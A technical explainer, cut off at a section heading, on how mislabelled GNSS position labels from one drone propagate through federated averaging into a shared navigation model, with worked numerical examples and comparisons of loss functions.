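# Mislabelled training data in federated learning and its effect on drone navigation

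## Federated learning and the position labels it trains on

Federated learning is a method of training one machine-learning model on data that stay on many separate devices. Each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server. The server combines these changes into a shared model and sends it back to all the devices. The devices, or the organisations that run them, are called participants. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They were thinking of phones, which hold photographs and typed messages that could improve a model but that their owners may not want to upload.

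Drone operators have a similar problem because a drone's camera can produce more footage than its radio link can carry, and some of that footage may be too sensitive to share. *Federated Learning for Object Detection* (2026), a study by the company Sherpa.ai, lists privacy, regulation, storage and bandwidth among the obstacles to collecting aerial images in one place.

Models of this kind usually learn from examples that pair an input with the correct answer, called the label. In navigation, the input may be a camera image and the label the position where the drone took it, known as a position label. A false position label teaches the model a false answer, and because all participants receive the same shared model, an error on one drone can reach the others. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, a review of the field by Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026), calls data a primary source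 of vulnerabilities and a major determinant of whether training goes well.

A hypothetical fleet of ten drones surveys one district. Each drone has a downward-facing camera and a receiver for GNSS, the satellite positioning systems such as GPS and Galileo. In good conditions, each drone stores its images with the positions from its receiver. The ten drones then train a shared model to work out a position from an image alone, which they will need when buildings block the satellite signals or somebody jams or counterfeits them. *Beyond Paired Data* (Amadei, Meinhardt-Llopis et al., 2025) describes image-based positioning as critical for drone autonomy where satellite signals are unusable. A ground station acts as the fleet's server, and each drone starts with 1,000 images.

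### One training round

In training, a model is a long list of numbers, its parameters. At the start of round $t$, the ground station sends the current parameters, $w_t$, to the drones taking part. McMahan and colleagues selected a random fraction of the participants each round, because adding more beyond a certain point brought diminishing returns.

Each drone then trains on its own images. It runs a small batch of them through the model and compares the outputs with the stored labels by means of a loss function, a number that grows as the answers get worse. It then shifts the parameters slightly so as to reduce the loss:

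$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

Here $b$ is the batch, $\ell$ is the loss on that batch, $\nabla \ell$ is the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which scales the step. The drone repeats this until it has gone through all its images a set number of times. Wrong labels affect the model during these steps even though the drone follows the procedure correctly, because the loss on a mislabelled image is lowest when the model gives the wrong position.

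The drones send their new parameters back, and the server averages them, giving more weight to participants with more data. This is federated averaging. Dutto, Berton and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative Visual Place Recognition through Federated Learning*, write the rule in a form that covers rounds in which only some participants take part:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k$$

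$S_t$ is the set of participants in round $t$. Each participant $k$ holds $n_k$ training examples, and $n$ is the total over all participants in the round. Participant $k$ has parameters $w_{t+1}^{k}$ after local training, and $w_{t+1}$ is the new shared model, which the server sends out at the start of the next round.

It often helps to look at the change that each participant made instead of its whole list of parameters. That change is the participant's update, $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^{k} - w_t$. The weights $n_k/n$ add up to one, so the same rule becomes

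$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k$$

The shared model changes by the weighted average of the drones' updates. If each of the ten drones has 1,000 images, each has a weight of one tenth. If one drone has 3,000 images and the other nine have 1,000 each, its weight rises to 3,000/12,000, or one quarter. If only five drones with equal data take part in a round, each has a weight of one fifth. The formula does not take into account whether the labels are correct.

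Averaging the parameters of two good neural networks can produce a very bad one, so it is not obvious that federated averaging should work. McMahan and colleagues tested this with two models for reading handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 examples. The average performed badly when the models started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it had a significantly lower loss on the full training set than either model. Federated averaging relies on this effect by starting every participant in a round from the same $w_t$.

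Some systems weight participants differently. *Federated Learning-Based Localization with Heterogeneous Fingerprint Database* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for training an indoor positioning model that weights each participant by the area it covered, measured as the convex hull of its recorded positions (the smallest convex outline that encloses them all). In a simulation where half of the eight participants moved at a tenth of the normal speed, and so covered less ground, this brought a 20 per cent gain over equal weights. Because the weights depend on the position labels, a faulty receiver that logged a few positions far outside the district would enlarge its drone's hull and give that drone more weight in the average.

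### What reaches the server

At the end of a round, the ground station has a list of parameters from each drone and a count of that drone's images, which is used for weighting. The lists are long. For example, the two digit-reading networks that McMahan and colleagues describe had about 199,000 and 1.66 million parameters. The images and position labels stay on the drones, so the operator of the server can't check a label by comparing the recorded position with the image. A wrong position affects the parameters, but so does every other example on that drone, and the list contains only their combined effect.

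Updates reveal some information about the data behind them. McMahan and colleagues point out that an update can never contain more information than that data and will generally contain much less. For some simple text models, though, the non-zero entries of an update reveal exactly which words a person has typed. Updates from larger image-processing networks are harder to read, although attacks remain possible. Some systems therefore add secure aggregation, a cryptographic layer that gives the server only the sum of the updates. Leakage from updates threatens privacy, but it does not give the operator a reliable way to audit labels.

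McMahan and colleagues count it as an advantage when labels arise on the device without anyone supplying them. This is reasonable on a phone, because the next word a person types is by definition the right answer for a model that predicts the next word. But a position label taken from a receiver is a measurement and can be wrong. The 2016 paper mentions participants that send corrupted updates but leaves them outside its scope, along with other practical difficulties, so federated averaging in its original form has no defence against them.

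### What a navigation model learns

The simplest way to pose the positioning task is as classification, where the model chooses from a fixed list of answers. The ten drones could divide their district into 100 numbered map cells. Each image's label is then a cell number, and the model assigns each cell a probability. A common loss is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the labelled cell. This loss ignores geography, so two models that give the labelled cell the same probability have the same loss, even if one favours the cell next door and the other favours a cell across the river. Cheng and colleagues used a classifier to find the right floor of a four-storey building, with 20 participants.

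In regression the model outputs numbers, here coordinates. To find the position on a floor, Cheng and colleagues used as their loss the straight-line distance between the predicted and the recorded position,

$$\ell(x, y; w) = \lVert F(x; w) - y \rVert_2$$

where $x$ is the input, $y$ the recorded position, $w$ the parameters and $F$ the model. Their inputs were the strengths of radio signals from fixed transmitters; for the drones, $x$ would be an image. This loss is a distance, so a prediction 30 metres from the label costs ten times as much as one 3 metres away.

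Dutto and colleagues took another route, place recognition, in which the model turns each image into a short list of numbers, its descriptor. To locate a new image, the system looks for the most similar descriptors in a collection of images with known positions. Training uses the position labels only to decide which images belong together. Images within 25 metres of each other are candidates for showing the same place, and images taken far apart count as different places. The loss for a triplet of images is

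$$\mathcal{L} = \max\left(D^2(q,p) - D^2(q,n) + m,\; 0\right)$$

where $q$ is the image in question, $p$ one from the same place, $n$ one from a different place, $D$ the distance between two descriptors and $m$ a margin. Training draws $q$ and $p$ together and pushes $q$ and $n$ apart. With a false position on $q$, it can draw together two images of different places. This is the nearest published relative of the ten-drone fleet, and Dutto and colleagues name a swarm of drones as a possible use, but their own images came from street level in 30 cities.

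A model can also predict a trajectory, the series of positions that a drone or another moving object will occupy over the next few seconds. This is regression with several positions as the output, and the labels are the positions that a sensor later recorded.

A flight policy is a model that maps what a drone senses to what it should do. It is often trained by reinforcement learning, in which the model improves through trial and reward without correct answers to copy. *Beyond Easy Clients* (2026) applies federated reinforcement learning to robot navigation. *Experience Constrained Hierarchical Federated Reinforcement Learning for Large-scale UAV Teams* (2026), from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, studies drone teams in hazardous places, where safety, energy and mission time limit how much a drone can try out. It finds that adding more learners does not necessarily help. Reinforcement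 learning of this kind has no position labels to get wrong, but a false position can still do harm if the reward depends on it, for instance if the drone earns credit for getting closer to its destination.

### Where position labels come from

A satellite receiver can attach a position label to every image with no extra effort. Dutto and colleagues used street-level images with GPS positions. Surveying takes more work because somebody has to measure a set of locations and then collect data at each. Cheng and colleagues relied on a site survey for their indoor positions because satellite signals are too weak inside buildings.

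A drone can also use its own position estimate as the label. The estimate typically combines satellite readings with data from motion sensors and sometimes a camera, so it remains available during a short loss of signal, but it may drift until the signal returns. Any error in the estimate becomes an error in the training label.

Matching drone images to satellite images with known coordinates gives better labels, and many image-based methods train on such pairs. Amadei and colleagues describe these pairs as costly to acquire and often unavailable, so they trained only on satellite images, which they altered to look more like a drone's view. Their labels therefore do not depend on the drone's receiver.

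The ten drones get their position labels from their satellite receivers, so their model is trained on data from the instrument it is supposed to replace.

### Federated training of drones in 2026

Much of the research uses existing data sets or simulators. Sherpa.ai's study split a public collection of military drone images into four partitions, which served as the nodes in place of aircraft. Its best small object detector scored 53 per cent higher on a standard measure of detection accuracy than detectors trained on one node's data alone, and came close to one trained on the pooled images. The study also notes that federated object detection for drones is considerably less explored than federated vision in general. An earlier poster by Yuksek, Yu and colleagues, *Federated Meta Learning for UAV Visual Navigation in Urban Airspace*, is closer to navigation. It proposes federated training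 of visual odometry, which estimates a drone's movement from successive camera frames, to support satellite positioning under GPS spoofing (the transmission of counterfeit signals). The work ran in a simulator, with outdoor evaluation still to come.

Other groups have used real equipment. *Tiny-DroNeRF* (Carboni, Cereda and colleagues, 2026) fitted the training of a three-dimensional scene model onto a chip that a 27-gram drone can carry. Each drone photographs an object from known positions and angles, and the drones merge their models after every 1,000 training steps. Image quality came within 0.6 decibels of training with all the pictures in one place. The reconstructed scene could help a drone plan its movements but does not give the drone's position. *Exploring Federated Learning for Thermal Urban Feature Segmentation* (2025), from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, also went beyond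 simulation, using thermal images that drones had taken over cities.

The evidence for field trials comes from a vendor's brochure. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Software* (2026) says the Swedish company has tested its system in live exercises, with real drone feeds and federated training across several nodes. The nodes are servers, command vehicles or laptops on the ground, and their models detect objects in video. The brochure also describes drones that continue to train after losing their link and merge their updates once they reconnect, but it presents this as a design feature and gives no flight results.

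The remaining examples are plans. NATO's innovation accelerator DIANA accepted Scaleout's project FEDAIR (Federated Aerial Intelligence for Recon) in February 2025, according to Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025). Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* says FEDAIR investigates federated learning in networks of drones and sensors, and that Scaleout and the French company AI Verse aim to improve counter-drone and surveillance models in the field. In 2026 IEEE AESS, the engineering association's aerospace and electronics society, called for proof-of-concept work on secure drone operations and listed federated learning that withstands poisoned data and updates among the open challenges. It offered up to $25,000 each for as many as four projects, with results due on 22 October 2026. The accompanying software includes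 simulated drone data and trains detectors of attacks such as GPS spoofing, with a ground station as the server.

None of these groups or companies reports a fleet in service that trains its own navigation model in this way. Two military programmes from 2026 share the data itself. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that Ukraine has opened battlefield data to British companies through a platform called Avengers AI Labs. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* describes an allied trial in which troops entered large numbers of battlefield images to build shared training data. When images are shared like this, a reviewer can open one and check its label.

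## Kinds of wrong position label

*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a poisoned participant as one that follows the training procedure exactly but has wrong labels on anywhere from a few to all of its training examples. The inputs stay clean, so in the drone fleet the images would be genuine and only the positions false.

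Obedience to the procedure separates mislabelling from what the field calls a Byzantine attack, in which a participant may send the server anything at all. A drone that trains correctly on false positions has less freedom, because its update still comes from real training on real images. Peng and colleagues express this as a limit on how far false labels can pull the training:

$$\lVert \nabla \tilde f_k(w) - \nabla f(w) \rVert \le A$$

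Here $f$ is the average loss over the honest participants, $\tilde f_k$ is mislabelled participant $k$'s loss on its own labels, and $A$ is a fixed number. They prove that such a limit exists for softmax regression, a simple kind of classifier, and report that it also holds in experiments with neural networks. They use it to show that plain averaging can withstand mislabelling better than rules designed to resist attacks. However, with 100 map cells, a class label can be wrong in only 99 ways, whereas a recorded coordinate can lie anywhere on Earth. In regression, $A$ would therefore depend on the loss function and on which positions the drone's software accepts.

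Satellite positioning is always slightly off, so a definition of a wrong label for drones also needs a tolerance. If a drone took an image at position $p$ and stored the label $y$, the position error is $e = y - p$. The label is wrong if $\lVert e \rVert > \tau$, where $\tau$ is the largest acceptable error for the task. An error of 10 metres matters little for a model that identifies the right 100-metre map cell, but a great deal for one that guides a landing.

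Peng and colleagues' two conditions leave out motive, although their example is of hackers who mark spam as legitimate mail to weaken a spam filter. A drone with a faulty clock can meet the conditions just as a saboteur can. Since "poisoning" normally implies a purpose, it helps to distinguish a wrong label, which is any label whose error exceeds the tolerance, from a poisoned label, which is a wrong label that somebody created to corrupt the training.

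### Who errs and what changes

In *Federated Learning for Robust Malware Detection under Noisy Labels and Malicious Sybils*, Augello, De Paola and Lo Re sort participants into three groups: honest ones with correct labels, honest ones with some wrong labels, and malicious ones that reverse their labels. An honest user may, for example, report a harmless program as malicious because it keeps crashing. Drones need a finer division, because an outsider can falsify an honest drone's labels and a participant can alter its model update without changing its labels.

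| Case | Source of the error | Position labels | Training and update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental error | Equipment, settings or surroundings | Wrong | Follow the procedure |
| Spoofed receiver | An outside transmitter | Wrong | Follow the procedure |
| Falsified labels | The participant | Wrong | Follow the procedure |
| Altered update | The participant | May all be correct | Depart from the procedure |

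Position labels can be wrong by accident. If the camera's clock runs one second behind the receiver's, a drone flying at 15 metres per second stores each image with a position 15 metres from the correct one. A wrong map datum (the reference frame that ties coordinates to the ground) shifts every position in the district by about the same amount. Buildings can also reflect satellite signals, which then reach the receiver late and distort its position estimate. *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association IATA, lists reflections and solar storms alongside deliberate interference as threats to satellite positioning.

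Spoofing feeds a drone's receiver counterfeit satellite signals, which usually puts false position labels in the training data. The drone's camera and software may be working correctly, and its operator may suspect nothing. IATA warns that spoofing can produce false positions without setting off a cockpit warning, and considers it harder to recognise than jamming, which drowns out the satellite signals. Jamming usually leaves training data without a position label, but it can still cause wrong labels if the drone fills the gap with its own drifting estimate. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, lists time shifts among the symptoms of spoofing, so a counterfeit signal could also cause images to be matched to the wrong positions.

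A participant that falsifies its labels edits the stored positions and then trains as usual. If the labels are map cells, this is called label flipping, because it replaces one class with another. Augello and colleagues study malicious participants that work this way and cannot directly alter the parameters they send.

Altering the update itself is called model poisoning. Checking the labels can miss it, because they may all be correct. The cause need not be hostile. Peng and colleagues mention data corruption and equipment failure as reasons why a participant may send incorrect messages.

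Backdoors are easy to confuse with mislabelling. A backdoor makes a model give a chosen wrong answer when the input contains a particular trigger, while leaving its answers to other inputs unchanged. Creating one typically involves changing the images as well as the labels, so it falls outside Peng and colleagues' definition. Nguyen and colleagues also treat participants with mislabelled data and backdoors as separate weaknesses of federated training. In the fleet, the common kind of false position label would cause errors on ordinary test images, but a backdoor might not.

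Spoofing a drone in flight can also produce wrong position labels. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (Yu, Kolotylo and colleagues, 2025) describes how a drone that accepts a counterfeit position can leave its intended route. This can happen without any model being trained or faulty. Spoofing produces false labels only if the drone is recording training images at the time. Those labels may then enter a training round weeks after the spoofing has stopped.

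### How common false satellite positions are

Most measurements of interference come from airliners. According to IATA, which uses data that aircraft record automatically, GPS signal losses rose from 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. Growth had nearly stopped by 2025, although late reports may still raise that year's figure. The figures cover only signal losses, and in February 2026 IATA was still developing a measure of spoofing.

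EASA's tables are more directly relevant to false positions. For the 30 days to 25 November 2026, they list 49 flight information regions (the blocks into which authorities divide airspace) with interference and mark ten for spoofing, including Tallinn, Sofia, Baghdad and Delhi. One sign EASA looks for is a pair of positions that an aircraft could only travel between at an impossible speed. A false position that drifts gradually from the true one would pass this check, so spoofing may be more widespread than the tables show.

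The Baltic region accounts for much of the documented interference in Europe. According to GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming* (2025), Sweden and five neighbouring countries counted nearly 123,000 disrupted flights between January and April 2025, and more than 27 per cent of the region's flights experienced interference in April. The count combines jamming with spoofing. In Sytas's *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (2026), Darius Kuliesius, deputy head of Lithuania's communications regulator, said that Russia had increased its spoofing antennas in Kaliningrad from three in early 2025 to 36, with a reach of 450 kilometres. He did not explain how that range was measured, and Russia has often denied such accusations.

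Interference also occurs far from any front line. IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026) reports that about fifty aircraft had GPS trouble for about twenty minutes. Dutch air traffic control considered jamming the likely cause. Gaur's *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns* reports that the Middle East crisis of early 2026 brought the highest concentration of jamming at sea on record.

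None of these figures is a rate for drones. In ERR News' *GPS interference across the Baltic region is eroding satellite navigation reliability*, Ivo Müürsepp of Tallinn University of Technology explains that the Earth's curvature and physical obstacles limit how far interference travels. A drone near the ground should therefore be less exposed to a distant transmitter than an airliner at cruising height. Interference can still affect receivers near the ground, though. Kuliesius told Sytas that online bus timetables in Klaipėda, 50 kilometres from the Kaliningrad border, stop working when interference peaks because they depend on GPS tracking. In IATA's sample of about 370,000 flights, receivers often needed more than 30 minutes to recover, longer than many small drones can stay in the air.

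Comparing the drones' positions would expose the simplest spoofing, because it makes every receiver in range report the same place. Tibaldo, Sathaye and colleagues (2025) showed in *GNSS-WASP* that this comparison can fail. Their prototype misled two receivers about 10 metres apart while preserving the distance between them with an average error of 0.97 metres. In simulations, an attack on four receivers in a square formation also went undetected. The researchers found that a dedicated array of receivers could still reveal the deception by collecting error statistics, though these checks would be slower and more complex. A pair of receivers is far smaller than a flying fleet, but the result means that agreement among drones does not prove their labels are correct.

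### The shape of a position error

Some position errors cancel out over many images and others do not. Suppose the fleet has $n$ images of one place $p$, with labels $y_i = p + b + \varepsilon_i$. All the labels share the offset $b$, while the scatter $\varepsilon_i$ varies independently around zero from image to image. A model that minimises squared distance does best by answering with the mean of the labels:

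$$\bar y = p + b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i$$

If the scatter has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in each direction, its mean over $n$ images has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. With $\sigma$ at 5 metres and 100 images, that is half a metre. The offset $b$ stays the same however many images the fleet collects. A model that minimises plain distance, as in the regression of Cheng and colleagues, instead approaches the point with the smallest total distance to all the labels. Symmetrical scatter cancels there too, but a shared offset remains.

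Slow drift is harder to average out than scatter because images taken close together have nearly the same error. If the error grows from zero by 2 metres a minute over a 20-minute flight, the average error is 20 metres, and taking pictures more often does not reduce it. More flights help only if their errors drift in different directions.

An average over the whole data set can hide swapped areas. Suppose images from the north of the district are labelled with positions in the south, and vice versa. The southward and northward errors can then cancel, making the average error across the fleet zero. The model still learns wrong positions in both areas, because it learns a separate answer for each place. Label errors cancel out in training only when they average to zero at the same place.

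The same fault can produce different patterns of error. The one-second clock error puts labels 15 metres ahead of the drone or behind it. If the drones always cross a street in the same direction, this offset is constant, but if they cross equally often in both directions, the errors average to zero. Reflections vary with the buildings and the positions of the satellites, so images from one hover may share an error that images from another day do not have.

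The effect of a wrong position label also depends on the type of model. If a model predicts which map cell an image comes from and the cells are 100 metres wide, a shift of 20 metres east moves a fifth of evenly spread images into the next cell, and a shift of 100 metres moves them all. In place recognition, a constant offset does no harm in training if each drone compares only its own images with one another, because the offset moves the positions of both images equally. It causes errors if the system later uses those images as its reference collection, because the system then reports their stored positions as answers. Drift can disrupt training, because when a drone revisits a street late in a flight, two images of the same place may be labelled as coming from different places.

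### Hard cases and intent

An honest drone with a spoofed receiver meets both of Peng and colleagues' conditions. Whether its labels count as poisoned in the narrower sense depends on the purpose of whoever ran the transmitter, who probably didn't know the fleet existed. *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), from CANSO, the association of air navigation service providers, states that civil operators suffer the effects without being direct targets. Müürsepp believes the interference near Russia's borders is mainly meant to protect strategic sites from drone attacks, but in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Interference in European Skies* (2025), Todd Humphreys considers an offensive origin more likely for interference from places such as Kaliningrad. On either account, the labels are wrong but nobody intended to corrupt a navigation model.

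An operator who carelessly loads the wrong map datum makes an accidental error, even if a warning appeared on the screen. If the operator learns of the mistake and keeps submitting updates from the same data, the case moves closer to falsification, because the operator now knows the labels are wrong.

A correct position label can also look impossible if its timestamp is wrong. For example, if a crew drives a drone 30 kilometres to a second site and the drone's clock resets on the way, the first image there may appear to come one minute after the last image at the old site. The implied speed of 1,800 kilometres per hour would fail a check like EASA's, even though both positions are right. Deleting the new images would remove good data without fixing the clock.

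The operator's response should take intent into account, because intent affects how the errors are likely to develop. A wrong datum causes the same error until somebody corrects it, and a spoofed drone can supply good labels again once its receiver has recovered. A participant that falsifies its labels may change its behaviour as soon as the operator reacts. Augello and colleagues' system isolates suspicious participants and then uses the shared model to relabel their doubtful examples. This suits an honest drone, which has good reason to cooperate, but a dishonest participant could ignore the corrections, so excluding it would be safer. Excluding an honest drone could deprive the shared model of its only correctly labelled images of some streets.

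The server cannot tell a spoofed drone from a dishonest one by their updates, which would be identical if both drones held the same images with the same false positions and trained with the same settings in the same order. Augello and colleagues expect malicious participants to resemble one another because they mislabel in the same way, but honest drones that flew past the same spoofing transmitter could also share an error. Evidence of motive has to come from outside the training process, for example from flight logs, interference notices for the area or an inspection of the receiver. During that investigation, the ground station can hold back the suspect drone's updates without treating its operator as an attacker.

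## How one participant's wrong labels change the shared model

A false position label reaches the shared model through the normal training procedure, so its effect can be calculated step by step.

### From label to average

Consider only the east-west coordinate. For an image $x$ with the true coordinate $y$, a model that predicts $F(x; w)$ has the squared-error loss and gradient

$$\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(F(x;w) - y)^2, \qquad \nabla \ell = (F(x;w) - y)\,\nabla F(x;w)$$

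where $\nabla F$ describes how the prediction responds to each parameter. If the drone stored $y + e$ instead of $y$, the gradient becomes

$$(F(x;w) - y)\,\nabla F(x;w) \;-\; e\,\nabla F(x;w)$$

The first term is the gradient a correct label would have given. The second comes from the label error and is proportional to it.

If drone $k$ takes one step using all its images, its update is $\Delta_k = -\eta \nabla \ell_k(w_t)$, where $\ell_k$ is its average loss. When all its labels are off by the same $e$, the update contains an extra $\eta\, e\, \overline{\nabla F}$, with the bar marking an average over the drone's images. The server multiplies this by the drone's weight, so the shared model changes by an additional

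$$\eta\,\frac{n_k}{n}\,e\,\overline{\nabla F}$$

With ten drones and equal data, a tenth of the extra term ends up in the model that every drone receives.

McMahan and colleagues showed that averaging after a single local step gives exactly the same result as one step on the pooled data. The fleet then trains as if one computer held all 10,000 images, 1,000 of them with wrong labels. Averaging neither amplifies nor removes the error. But Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) note in *Federated Art Chase*, a study of a classifier for hand-drawn sketches, that the results match only if each participant takes one plain gradient step and all use the same learning rate.

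### One drone in ten, 40 metres off

In a simplified model, the only learned parameter is a number, $b$, which the model adds to every east-west position it predicts. Everything else in the model is correct, so $b$ should be 0. Nine drones have accurate labels, but the tenth drone's labels are all 40 metres too far east. The value of $b$ that best fits drone $k$'s labels, $c_k$, is therefore 0 for the first nine drones and 40 for the tenth. Each drone's loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(b - c_k)^2$ and its gradient is $b - c_k$. With a learning rate of one half, a single step moves each drone's copy of $b$ halfway from the shared value to $c_k$.

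| Round | $b$ at the start | Tenth drone's update | Each honest drone's update | Average update | $b$ at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 m | +20 m | 0 m | +2 m | 2 m |
| 2 | 2 m | +19 m | −1 m | +1 m | 3 m |
| 3 | 3 m | +18.5 m | −1.5 m | +0.5 m | 3.5 m |
| 4 | 3.5 m | +18.25 m | −1.75 m | +0.25 m | 3.75 m |

After $t$ rounds, the shared offset is $b_t = 4(1 - 2^{-t})$ metres, which approaches 4 metres as $t$ grows. At that offset, the tenth drone's update of +18 metres cancels the other nine drones' updates of −2 metres each. All ten drones then place themselves 4 metres too far east, including the nine whose labels were right.

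The limit is the weighted mean of the drones' best values, $\sum_k (n_k/n)\, c_k$. *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses a model with the same structure, in which each participant's loss is a squared distance from its own best point and the pooled optimum is the mean of those points.

If only half of the tenth drone's labels are wrong, the limit falls to 2 metres. *Poison to Detect* (2025) calculates the overall share of wrong labels under federated averaging by multiplying each participant's share of wrong labels by its share of the data, then adding the results. In this case, the overall share is one half times one tenth, or 5 per cent. If the tenth drone instead has 3,000 images, all with false labels, its weight is one quarter and the limit rises to 10 metres.

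At the honest participants' optimum, the gradient of their loss is zero. Peng and colleagues proved that under plain averaging, the squared size of this gradient can stay on the order of $\delta^2 A^2$ however long training runs, where $\delta$ is the share of mislabelled participants and $A$ is the limit on how far their labels can pull the gradient. The example is consistent with this theorem. In it, $\delta$ is 0.1 and $A$ is 40, so $\delta A$ is 4, and the gradient of the honest loss, which equals $b$, also ends at 4.

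When the false labels stop, every remaining best value is 0 and the error halves each round, from 4 metres to 2, 1 and then 0.5. After six rounds it is about 6 centimetres. The result here is the same whether the tenth drone corrects its labels or leaves the fleet. Neural networks can recover too, according to *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020). But recovery takes further training, so if the operator stopped training after round four and installed the model, the drones would keep an error of 3.75 metres.

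### Who else has photographed the area

The example so far has used one offset for the whole district. An image-based model can usually tell areas apart and, in effect, learn a separate offset for each. Images from the drones with correct labels then counteract the tenth drone's wrong labels only in the areas those images cover.

Suppose each drone still moves every offset it has data for halfway to its own best value. A drone with no images of an area leaves that area's offset unchanged, but the server still includes the unchanged value in the average.

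| Drones with images of the area | False labels there | Error after 1 round | Error after 10 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten, equally | 10% | 2 m | 4.0 m | 4 m |
| The tenth and one honest drone, equally | 50% | 2 m | 13.0 m | 20 m |
| Only the tenth | 100% | 2 m | 16.1 m | 40 m |

The errors are identical after one round but approach a tenfold difference as the number of rounds grows. An early test of the shared model could therefore miss the areas where errors will end up largest. Even a later test could miss them if it averages over the district, because an area that only one drone visits may supply few of the test images.

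Coverage also affects recovery. Suppose the operator excludes the tenth drone once the errors have reached their limits. In the area it shared with one drone with correct labels, the remaining drone has a weight of one ninth and needs about 12 rounds to halve the error. Where only the tenth drone flew, the 40-metre error remains, because no other drone has data that would change it. Correcting the tenth drone's labels and keeping it in the fleet would halve that error in about 14 rounds. In areas that only one drone has photographed, correcting the labels is therefore better than excluding the drone, provided the operator can trust the corrections.

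### How the loss function changes the result

When training minimises squared error, the shared model shifts in proportion to the false offset. If the tenth drone's labels were off by 400 metres instead of 40, the shared offset would approach 40 metres instead of 4. One receiver with a large error can therefore do more harm than several with small errors.

Absolute error, $|b - c_k|$, is the one-dimensional version of the straight-line distance that Cheng and colleagues used. For any $b$ between 0 and 40, the ten drones' losses add up to $9b + (40 - b) = 40 + 8b$, which is lowest at $b = 0$. The optimum stays at $b = 0$ whether the tenth drone's labels are off by 40 metres or 400. More generally, minimising absolute error leads to the median, a result that *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) calls well known.

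If the honest labels scatter normally around the true position with a standard deviation of 5 metres, and a tenth of all labels lie far to the east, the median shifts by about 0.7 metres. Larger shares of false labels can cause a sudden error. Ignoring scatter, when half the labels in an area are false, every estimate from 0 to 40 metres has the same absolute loss. Once false labels are in the majority, the best estimate jumps to 40 metres, whereas under squared error it would have risen gradually with the share of false labels.

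Huber loss lies between the two, with a squared penalty for small errors and a linear one for large errors. If the penalty switches from squared to linear at 10 metres, the ten-drone example settles at about 1.1 metres and stays there even if the false offset grows to 400 metres.

These results for absolute error and Huber loss assume that the drones take small steps and the server averages often. Suppose instead that each drone trains until $b$ fits its own labels. Nine drones then return 0, the tenth returns 40, and the average is 4 metres again, even with absolute error. The median protects a model only if labels from different drones compete within the same optimisation, and long local training prevents that. If no drone can move $b$ by more than 9 metres in a round, the shared value settles at 1 metre, where the tenth drone's +9 cancels nine updates of −1. (A server can also take a median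 across the updates, which is a defence and not a property of the loss.)

A classifier that chooses among map cells responds differently again. It computes a score for each cell from a list of features, $h$, that it has extracted from the image, and converts the scores into probabilities. Perifanis and Pavlidis give the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for such a model. For the weights behind cell $j$'s score it is

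$$(q_j - \mathbf{1}[y = j])\,h$$

where $q_j$ is the probability the model gives cell $j$, and $\mathbf{1}[y = j]$ equals 1 if the label is $j$ and 0 otherwise. Replacing the right cell by a wrong one changes the gradient for just those two cells. The training step then lowers the right cell's score, compared with a step on the correct label, and raises the wrong cell's score by the same amount. The distance between the cells does not enter the formula, which helps to explain the fixed limit $A$ that Peng and colleagues proved for softmax regression. Their limit is at most $2\sqrt{K}$ times the length of the largest average feature vector on any participant, where $K$ is the number of classes, and no property of the false labels appears in it.

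Suppose ten images of one place look alike to the model, and one of them is labelled as a neighbouring cell. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model gives the right cell a probability of 0.9 and the neighbour 0.1. The model still picks the right cell, but with less confidence. If all the wrong labels are for the same cell, the model's choice changes only when they outnumber the correct ones. If they are spread over several cells, the model can pick the right cell even when fewer than half of the labels are correct, for example when 40 per cent are correct and six wrong cells have 10 per cent each.

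The software that uses the classifier can undo this protection. If it reports a probability-weighted average of the cell centres instead of the most probable cell, a 10 per cent probability for a neighbouring cell 100 metres away shifts the reported position by 10 metres.

Perifanis and Pavlidis tested the effect of coverage on a classifier trained by ten participants. Some participants labelled all their drawings of circles as doughnuts, and the researchers measured what share of 500 test circles the shared model then classified as doughnuts. Without false labels, the share was 0.6 per cent.

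| Mislabelled participants | Their share of all training data | Share of all circles relabelled | Test circles taken for doughnuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 50.1% | 21.4% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 34.3% | 64.3% | 12.6% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 97.8% |

Five mislabelled participants with half of the training data had no measurable effect because they held only about a fifth of the circles, while three did harm because they held 64.3 per cent. This supports the coverage argument, with classes of drawings in place of areas of a city. If the model had simply followed the majority label, it would have misclassified most circles in the second case, but it misclassified only an eighth. It had learned circles correctly before the federated rounds began, and the error was still rising when the run ended after 50 rounds. Each row is a single run, so the experiment shows the direction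 of the effect better than its exact size.

### Where real training departs from the example

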